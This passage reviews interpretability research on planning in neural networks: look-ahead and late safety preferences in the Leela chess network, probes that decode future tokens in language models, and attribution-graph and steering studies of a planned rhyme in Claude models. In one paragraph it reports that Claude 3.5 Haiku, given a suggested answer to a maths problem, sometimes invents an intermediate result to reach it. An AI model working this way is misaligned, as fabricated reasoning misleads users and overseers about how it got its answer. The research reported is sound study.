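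Leela needs an adapted version because it rescales its activations after every addition. If $\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1}$ is the input to layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell=\mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1})\big),\qquad \mathbf{h}_\ell=\mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha\mathbf{h}'_\ell+\mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathbf{h}'_\ell)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for the attention heads, $\mathrm{FFN}$ for the small network that processes each square, $\mathrm{LN}$ for the rescaling and $\alpha$ for a constant. To read the move preference after layer $k$, Sandmann and colleagues set $\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\mathrm{FFN}$ to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. This method has no trained parts. Some other versions of the lens train a decoder to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide any disagreement between a middle layer and the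 output.

The network never uses these intermediate readings itself, so they might have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the readings play chess against one another. The reading from the input alone earned a rating of 351. Ratings then rose to about 1,000 by layer 6 and barely improved until layer 11. They reached 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at the final output. (The first layer is layer 0, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

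The readings therefore contain real chess knowledge, but they do not converge smoothly on the final move. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking, whereas in GPT-2 the agreement grows steadily with depth. The late change fits the earlier work on L12H12, which is in layer 12.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues noticed that middle layers solved some puzzles that the full network got wrong. They call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. They collected 8,648 forgotten Lichess puzzles that were also difficult for a much weaker network. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Similar filters produced 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

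In one forgotten puzzle, Black wins by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture has a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% at the output, where Leela gives a higher probability to retreating the queen to c8. Yet when Leela evaluates the position after the capture, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning.

Ranking the correct move first after an early layer is not by itself evidence of look-ahead. In this example, the capture was already the top choice after layer 0, with a probability of 46%, which is probably too early for Leela to have computed its consequences. The high ranking could come from a simple bias toward captures. The correct move was still ranked first at layer 13 in only 44% of the forgotten puzzles. The claim that Leela computes the solution and then overrides it therefore depends on the three look-ahead tests.

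The first test, patching, was suited to 5,597 of the forgotten puzzles. In these, the square of the third move again had an unusually large effect on the correct first move, even though Leela did not play that first move. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching this square did more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles.

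The second test cut the connection in L12H12 from the third-move square to the first-move square. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, as it had in the original study. In 61.6%, cutting this one connection had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 together. In the queen example, it reduced the probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. L12H17 and a head in the next layer, L13H3, behaved similarly, which supports part of Cruz's account.

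The third test used probes, which identified the target square of the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of this gap may arise only because those puzzles are harder to decode. The researchers also had to give the probe the square of the correct first move, since Leela had chosen a different move. The result therefore shows that Leela stores the continuation of the winning move, but not that it has identified that move as the best.

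None of these tests establishes that look-ahead is why a late layer favours the correct move. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, against 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting the matching connection in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds on how often the ranking depends on look-ahead, because information about later moves can take other routes. But in many of the puzzles, the middle layers might have found the move in some other way.

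### A late preference for safe play

The correct first move in a forgotten puzzle is almost always forcing. It is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of cases, and in 68.3% Leela replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, they used terms such as king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand. If $c(s)$ is the value of one of these terms in position $s$, and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, the preference of layer $\ell$ for that term is

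$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m)-c(s)],$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the logit lens reads for the move. In other words, it is the average change in king safety, for example, if the layer chose the moves. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Their preference for creating threats and exposing the opponent's king declined.

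This is only a correlation, so the researchers tested for a causal effect by steering the network. They found a direction in the activations that would make the complete network respond less to the opponent's threats, then shifted every square's activations in that direction after layer 13. Using a fixed direction and strength, they recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose those settings.

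The controls make general disturbance an unlikely explanation. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, Leela normally solves 88.6%. The researchers chose the steering strength on a random half, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. With steering, Leela solved an average of 92.4% of the test half. They tuned the strength of 50 random vectors in the same way, and these did much worse. At the fixed strength, steering let Leela solve 519 puzzles it had failed before, but also made it fail 129 it had solved.

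These results fit a safety preference but don't isolate it. The same steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover existing solutions. Puzzles reward forcing moves, so almost any push towards aggression should help with them. Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection by measuring how well each Stockfish term identifies captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that identified these moves better also tended to steer better. Three of the four safety terms still steered better than this relationship predicted, while the term for the safety of the player's own king was only slightly above the prediction. The researchers have not found the components that produce the preference.

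The researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of them, so the training targets almost always favored the correct move. The output at layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones, so the final layer helps much more often than it hurts. A likely explanation is that caution helps in ordinary games, and that Leela applies it even in the rare positions where it is a mistake.

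In forgotten puzzles, cutting the look-ahead connection made the correct move even less likely, so the look-ahead information did reach the output and favour that move, but other influences outweighed it. Sandmann and colleagues' conclusion that Leela computes the correct solution but does not use it is therefore slightly too strong. A wrong move also does not show that the network cannot look ahead. A researcher could find L12H12, confirm by ablation that it carries information about a winning continuation, and still predict the wrong move. Predicting what Leela will play also requires knowing what competes with the look-ahead and how strongly.

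The complete engine usually corrects the error. When it examined only one position, it played the network's top move and so solved none of the forgotten puzzles. With eight positions it solved 53.7%, and with 2,048 it solved 99.1%.

### How independent the repeats are

Cruz used the network that Jenner and colleagues had retrained and a modified version of their code. For the third and fifth moves, Cruz also used their puzzles. The third-move experiment, which agrees with theirs, is therefore close to a reanalysis of the same data. The results on later moves and alternative lines are new, but any peculiarity of the network or the code would carry over to them.

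Sandmann and colleagues also built on Jenner's code, took their puzzles from the same Lichess database, and used the same weak network to select difficult ones. But they supplied the real history of each game and studied the original Leela network, before the extra training, so the look-ahead mechanism is not a by-product of that training. The forgotten puzzles, which the original study had left out, are also a new kind of test. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes but did not repeat the look-ahead tests or the steering on those networks. All the causal evidence in the three studies comes from one network and a lightly retrained copy of it.

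## Decoding future words from language models, and why it falls short of planning

Language models write one token at a time, and their basic training scores each prediction of the next token separately. Before researchers had good tools for finding and altering a planned word, most of them asked the simpler question of whether a model's activations contain information about words it has not written yet. The activations often do, but it is much harder to show that this information amounts to a plan.

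### Later words and the next paragraph

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read several upcoming tokens from the activations at a single position and layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New". They asked whether the activations at "in" also reveal that "York" will follow "New".

Linear probes on a middle layer identified the token after next in 20 to 30% of cases for most kinds of token. The researchers did better when they used GPT-J as the decoder. They ran it on an unrelated prompt, replaced the activations at the last position with those from the token being studied, and looked at what it predicted. When they trained the unrelated prompt to bring out as much information as possible, accuracy rose above 48%. A baseline that used only counts of neighbouring tokens scored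 20.1%. Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next-token prediction, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

The 48% figure probably overstates how much information the activations contain about future tokens. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also supplied the tokens in between, so the altered run had already received "New" when it had to predict "York". The transplanted activations therefore only had to supply enough context to make "York" a likely continuation of "New", and did not have to contain "York" itself. The linear probes were not given the tokens in between. Pal and colleagues do not call their result planning.

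To decode text further ahead, researchers have looked at the blank line between two paragraphs. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) found that patching the activations at this blank line transferred a good deal of information about the paragraph that followed. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) used two decoders to measure how much information the blank line holds in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. One decoder inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it generate text. The other was a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate model could turn into text.

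Both decoders produced text about as similar to the real paragraph as the text Llama produced when given only the paragraph's first five tokens. The linear map's text had the right subject, or a related one, in 76% of cases, compared with 4% for a blank prompt and 99% for Llama with the full context, but it reproduced details with some supporting facts in only 3% of cases. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, they recovered the general subject fairly often but little else.

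They also tested when information about the next paragraph appears by asking Gemma-2-9B to write a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on another. Text decoded just before the blank line between them had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. This rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. The researchers call the model "relatively myopic". Since the prompt had specified both topics, even at the blank line the model may only be looking up its next instruction. In a post on the same work, also titled *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov distinguishes explicit steering, in which a model represents a longer-term outcome and returns towards it if disturbed, from implicit steering, in which it follows well-learned formulas from one state to the next. Pochinkov considers the evidence for explicit planning in Llama weak.

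### Predicting a whole answer from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, made a stronger claim. They trained small nonlinear probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties of its answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a story
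- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its stance on a statement would match the facts

They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each with and without the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. The probes beat chance on all six properties, and still did on new datasets for the same task. In further tests on length and animals, larger models gave better results than smaller ones from the same family. The probes also predicted answer length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

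Dong and colleagues define response planning as successful prediction of this kind, so they conclude that the models plan. But most of these properties could be predictable without a plan. Someone who reads only the prompt can often guess whether the answer will be long, or roughly how many steps a maths problem takes. A probe for whether the answer will be correct may only detect how hard the question is, since a model presumably doesn't plan to answer incorrectly. Probing a different model's activations on the same prompt would have been a useful control, because those activations would reflect the question but not the first model's plans. Dong and colleagues point out that length and reasoning steps were hard to predict from early layers, which suggests that the wording of the prompt is not enough. But later layers also represent the prompt's meaning better, which may explain the difference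 without a plan.

They also applied the probes for animals and correctness at later points in the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial outline, followed by more local writing and then a final phase in which the accumulated text makes the outcome clearer. A simpler possible explanation for the dip is that they trained the probes at the end of the prompt, and the model may encode the same information differently in the middle of an answer.

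### Predictable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on shows why decoding a model's later outputs from its activations does not establish that the model plans. The current number determines all the later ones, so a probe that can decode "4" from the activations can learn to output "10" as the number three places ahead. The probe will always be right, even if the model only adds two to the last number, because the probe itself can compute the later number. As with Leela, comparing it with a probe on an untrained network would not expose the mistake.

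Hanna and Ameisen also used Dong and colleagues' story task to test whether models use the information that such probes find. They gave each model the first sentence of each of 1,000 children's stories and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the stories in which the model chose one of its four most common animals, and trained probes to predict the choice from the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, they largely reproduced the original result, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Probes on two newer models, Qwen-3 8B and 32B, scored close to 0.6, and probes on the other Qwen-3 models scored lower.

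They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied the last token's activations at every layer from the second prompt to the first. If the information the probes found determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should then have appeared in the first story. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched, and in more than 70% the animal did not change. Some of the matches may be due to chance, since there are only a few common animals a story could switch to.

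The patching worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen models, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a model might store its choice in several places. After the swap, the model could still use the original first sentence to choose an animal. The test is therefore evidence that the activations the probes read don't act as a plan, but it doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the task requires planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious, so the model didn't need to choose a fox before writing those words.

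### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even when a model uses earlier activations to write later words, it is unclear why it computed them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes whatever helps with the next token, and this also turns out to be useful later.

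Ordinary training can produce both. Later positions read the activations at earlier ones, so an error in a later prediction also changes how the model learns to compute at earlier positions. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as used at position $i$. The training signal for the computation at position $i$ is

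$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The first term trains the computation to help predict the next token, and the sum trains it to help predict later ones. Wu and colleagues' *myopic training* removes the sum. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to improve later predictions. Their *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

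They first built a task in which pre-caching should help a lot. At each position $n$, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is just $x_n$. If it is on, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}).$$

Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It is easier to compute one sine at each position, before it is needed, and add the sines up when the switch comes on. The normally trained networks seem to have learned to do this. With the switch on 30% of the time, their error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero. They learned it even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about nine sines in ten were never needed. Probes could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer. Here the probes could not have computed the sine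 from the number themselves, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in multiplication. They padded the numbers with extra zeros, which gave the model more positions at which to compute but no new information. The padding raised a normally trained model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers to 99%, but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%.

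In ordinary text, the gap was much smaller. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained from scratch, had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. A model trained to predict only the next token, while reading earlier activations from the normal model, had a loss of 3.26. That is only 0.02 below the normal model's loss, which suggests that the normal model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to explain most of what GPT-2 carries forward.

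Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia family, tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. The experiment started from models that had already had normal training, though, so part of the gap may reflect how well each one adapted to the new rule. The texts used in the experiment's own training were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

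A small myopia gap does not rule out planning. If a model represents "accountant" in order to choose "an" over "a", the representation helps predict the next token, so myopic training could produce it too. A model can also pre-cache without planning. The stored sines are inputs to a later calculation, and the network can compute them without representing any later output.

### What decoding can establish

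Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues give the best defence of decoding. They define planning at a given scale as the presence of decodable information about content at that scale, and deliberately don't specify a mechanism, which makes the claim easy to test in any model. They accept the usual limits of probes and leave open how far the decoded signals cause the model's output.

Decoding can still rule out the simplest view of language models, that the activations at each position contain only information useful for predicting the next token. The transplant experiments go a little further than ordinary probes, since the model itself turns the transplanted activations into later words. But it does so in a nearly empty context, and in the original context it might rely on the prompt instead of those activations.

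Decoding is also a useful first step, because it shows where and when an intervention is worth trying. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues' probes supplied the vectors they later used for steering. How far ahead decoding works also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations contain about tokens at increasing distances. This information faded steadily with distance on a grammar-based task but stayed comparatively high on path-finding problems. Path-finding is therefore a more promising place to look for long-range plans.

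For some practical purposes, it does not matter whether the model uses the decoded information. *PreMaQ* (2026) describes a method that predicts how maintainable a model's code will be from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any of it. An accurate prediction is a useful warning even if it reflects only the difficulty of the request.

GPT-J, GPT-2 and Pythia are now old and small, but in newer models too, decoding a future word does not show that the model uses it. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the coming rhyme better in larger Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but patching at the line break had almost no effect in any Llama-3 model, from one billion to 70 billion parameters.

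## Attribution graphs: the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an example of a language model using a representation of a later word to write the words before it. The researchers found a representation of the word "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model had written any of the line that ends in "rabbit". When they suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in a different rhyme.

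"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" starts from the word the model wrote and traces its causes back through the network, using a diagram called an attribution graph, rather than training a probe to look for rhymes.

### A more readable copy of the model

Besides its attention heads, a transformer has layers of neurons that process each position separately. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, therefore uses a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, trained to imitate the neurons. This network is made of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many stand for something recognisable, such as a particular word or a rhyme sound.

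Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitation of that layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$, the features there have activations

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the neurons' output at layer $\ell$ is

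$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ and the neurons' real output, and penalises the transcoder for activating many features. Because each feature can write to many layers, a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature to represent a concept that persists through the network. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept appears as a long chain of nearly identical features, which is harder to read.

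The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Its imitation is far from perfect, with a normalised error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

To make the copy's output match the original model's exactly on a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and position equal to whatever the features did not reproduce. They keep the attention heads but fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, at their values in the original model. Because these changes guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

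### From features to a graph

Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. (The researchers also fix the factors by which the model rescales its activations.) If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, the arrow from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The graph also has nodes for the prompt tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, so researchers cannot trace causes back past them.

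Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. It typically removes 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers label features by reading passages that activate them, then group features that seem to have the same role. This takes judgement and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a few hours even for a prompt of only tens of words.

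The finished graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or activated groups of features in Haiku itself and checked whether the effects matched the graph. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

### "Rabbit" before the second line

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the last word and found that an important part of it was at the newline token between the two lines. They had expected the model to improvise, combining features for rhyme and meaning only at the end of the second line.

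A second graph, for the word "like", included the same "rabbit" features. The table combines the main steps of the two graphs.

| Position | Active features | What they promote |
|---|---|---|
| "it", at the end of the first line | Rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et" | Features for candidate words |
| The newline | "rabbit" and "habit" | Features at later positions |
| Just before "like" | Comparisons, as in "like a" | The word "like" |
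| Just before the last word | Features that promote "rabbit" as output | The word "rabbit" |

The graph for "like" matters more to the question of planning. If the "rabbit" features affected only the last word, Haiku might have retrieved a rhyme early and stored it until needed, which would be forward planning without backward planning. An effect on "like" means that the stored word also helps shape the words leading up to it, since a comparison is a convenient way to connect a man's hunger to a rabbit.

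Both graphs are more complicated than the table shows. Some features respond to the "ab" sound in "grab", which "rabbit" and "habit" share. Another feature, in a late layer, makes "rabbit" *less* likely just before the model writes it, while making the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues often found such features and suspect, but are not sure, that they regulate the model's confidence.

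The newline is a plausible place to store a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found other important information on newlines and punctuation marks, such as whether a user's request is harmful. The *ParaScopes* decoders had also recovered the subject of a coming paragraph from the blank line before it. In the couplet, the researchers could also change what was stored on the newline and see what the model wrote.

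### Changing the planned word

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made Haiku write a line ending in "habit", the other candidate. The words leading up to the rhyme, including "like", also changed to suit the new ending. The new line made sense and still rhymed with "grab it", whereas a general disturbance might have spoiled the rhyme or the grammar.

The researchers also activated a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. Haiku then wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. If the intervention had changed only the model's record of the sound it has to rhyme with, we would expect lines ending in a variety of words that rhyme with "green", rather than in "green" itself.

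To find out where the intervention works, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated the "green" feature at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. If activating the feature simply made "green" more likely from then on, it should also have worked at other tokens, especially those closer to the end of the line. Haiku seems to retrieve the planned word from the newline in particular.

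In another set of experiments, Lindsey and colleagues let the model write the whole second line again after each intervention. They took 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. The interventions changed the structure of the line as well as its ending.

They then tested the method beyond the carrot couplet by injecting "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Haiku normally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Another poem, about raindrops, ended with "like a timid hare" after the "rabbit" injection. The researchers count this as a success, although the line doesn't end in "rabbit". The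 result suggests that the feature represents some of the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word itself.

The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers give it, not how often it makes one on its own. Few of these poems would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" without an intervention, so the injections clearly caused the new endings. But a model that can write towards a word stored at the newline might still not do so in many poems.

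### What the patching method guarantees

Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is automatic. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so researchers have to choose a range of layers in which to change it. If they changed it at every layer and let the model respond freely, they could count its effect twice, once through their own changes and again through later layers' responses to them.

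Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They hold the neurons' outputs within the chosen range of layers at their original values plus the intended change, and the model resumes normal computation only after the last layer of the range. Features inside the range therefore cannot react to one another. The intervention has exactly the direct effects there that the graph predicts, so a drop in a feature's activation within the range doesn't confirm anything about Haiku.

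After the range, the prediction can fail because the graph missed a mechanism that outweighs the predicted effect, or because it includes an indirect path that doesn't exist in the real model. The model's output comes after every such range, so Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the output as their most important evidence. Most of the evidence for the planned rhyme consists of these effects, which makes it less vulnerable to this problem than a claim about how two features inside the network interact.

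The size of the effects is harder to interpret. To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, which is a stronger and less natural change than removing it. They also typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. The experiments therefore show that changing the newline features can redirect the line, but they provide little evidence of how much the line normally depends on those features.

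The graph also doesn't explain how attention patterns form, because it treats them as fixed. Information at the newline can influence a later word only if attention carries it there. The graph shows that this happens, but not why the model attends to the newline or how it selects what to retrieve. If changes in attention helped determine Haiku's choice between "rabbit" and "habit", the graph would omit their contribution.

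The transcoder may also misrepresent the steps in between. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the actual effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Their predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but the errors grew over later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the real path. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this.

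Haiku may therefore get from a rhyme sound to a finished line through more steps than the graph shows, or through different ones. That would undermine the graph's account of how the model plans, but it would do less to weaken the claim that the model plans at all, because changing the "rabbit" features at the newline still changes both the last word and the words leading up to it.

### How far the example goes

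Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned, and the method cannot distinguish between the two. Missing features are a realistic possibility because the transcoder's reconstruction error is above 20%, but that doesn't justify assuming that Haiku planned in those poems.

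The researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are all successes, which the researchers describe as existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". A few selected cases are enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, but not to estimate how often it does so or to tell whether it plans in ordinary prose, where the end of a sentence is usually much less constrained.

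The features for "rabbit" and "habit" compete in Haiku, since suppressing one lets the other determine the line. Lindsey and colleagues count the presence of both as a sign of planning, because the model considers alternatives and not just its most likely output. But the couplet experiments do not show that the model works out what line each word would lead to and then picks the better one. "Rabbit" could win because the first line mentions a carrot. This is a weaker form of evaluation than in the Sokoban agent, which drops a route that runs into a wall.

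The same paper describes Haiku working backwards on hard maths problems. When Lindsey and colleagues included a suggested answer with the problem, the model sometimes made up an intermediate result that would lead to that answer. As in the couplet, the later output shaped an earlier one, but here the user supplied the target. The example is therefore evidence that the model can write towards a given target, but doesn't show that it chooses targets itself.

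Other groups cannot check these findings directly, because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights. They can only look for similar behaviour in open models. Maar and colleagues did this and report planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku.

### The same question in newer Claude models

Anthropic studied the rabbit couplet again in 2026 with a different tool and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They trained the two together and scored each description by how accurately the second copy could rebuild the activation from it.

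The description for the newline after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Like a result from a powerful probe, this is weak evidence by itself, because the network that writes the description is a full language model and could guess "rabbit" from a carrot and a rhyme even if Opus had not. The descriptions also contain made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, points out that this one quotes a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

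The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and took the difference, $\Delta$. They then steered Opus at the newline alone by changing its activation $\mathbf{h}$ to

$$\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At a strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

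This evidence is weaker than the Haiku result. The edit also turned the carrot into cheese, so the mouse may have come partly from a changed record of the first line, not only from a changed plan. When the researchers replaced the whole activation at the newline with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus kept its original rhyme. They suggest that its plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

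The same replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This supports the original finding because the new method does not depend on the transcoder, its hand-labelled features or constrained patching. But the result comes from the same company and concerns the same couplet, so it adds little evidence about how often Haiku plans.

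A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provides a clearer example in a newer model. It uses a refinement of the logit lens, the method that Sandmann and colleagues applied to Leela. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

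$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

From this they derived a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the vector for "fight", for instance, tends to make the model more likely to write "fight", either immediately or later.

The researchers gave Sonnet the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The researchers then replaced the "fight" component of the activations with "light" and left everything else unchanged. The line now ended with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most because "morning" comes before the rhyme and suits the new word, as backward planning requires.

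Unlike the "green" experiment in Haiku, this one made the swap at every position. It therefore does not show where Sonnet stores the plan, and the swap may have directly affected the choice of "morning" when the model reached that word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing after such a swap, but in the paper's example only the last two words change. That example is also a single couplet. The paper's larger tests use factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has.

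A broader experiment in the same paper removed the ten most active of these vectors at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Sonnet still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This is consistent with the vectors carrying planned rhymes, but translation and summarising also got worse, so the loss may have little to do with rhyme.

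Anthropic also published three outside commentaries on this work. Neel Nanda's commentary (2026) includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

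## Steering and patching: rhyme experiments on open models

Maar and colleagues used steering, a much simpler tool than a transcoder, to look for planned rhymes like Haiku's in 23 open models. The models have 1 to 32 billion parameters and come from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Nearly all of them are included in two versions, before and after instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests).

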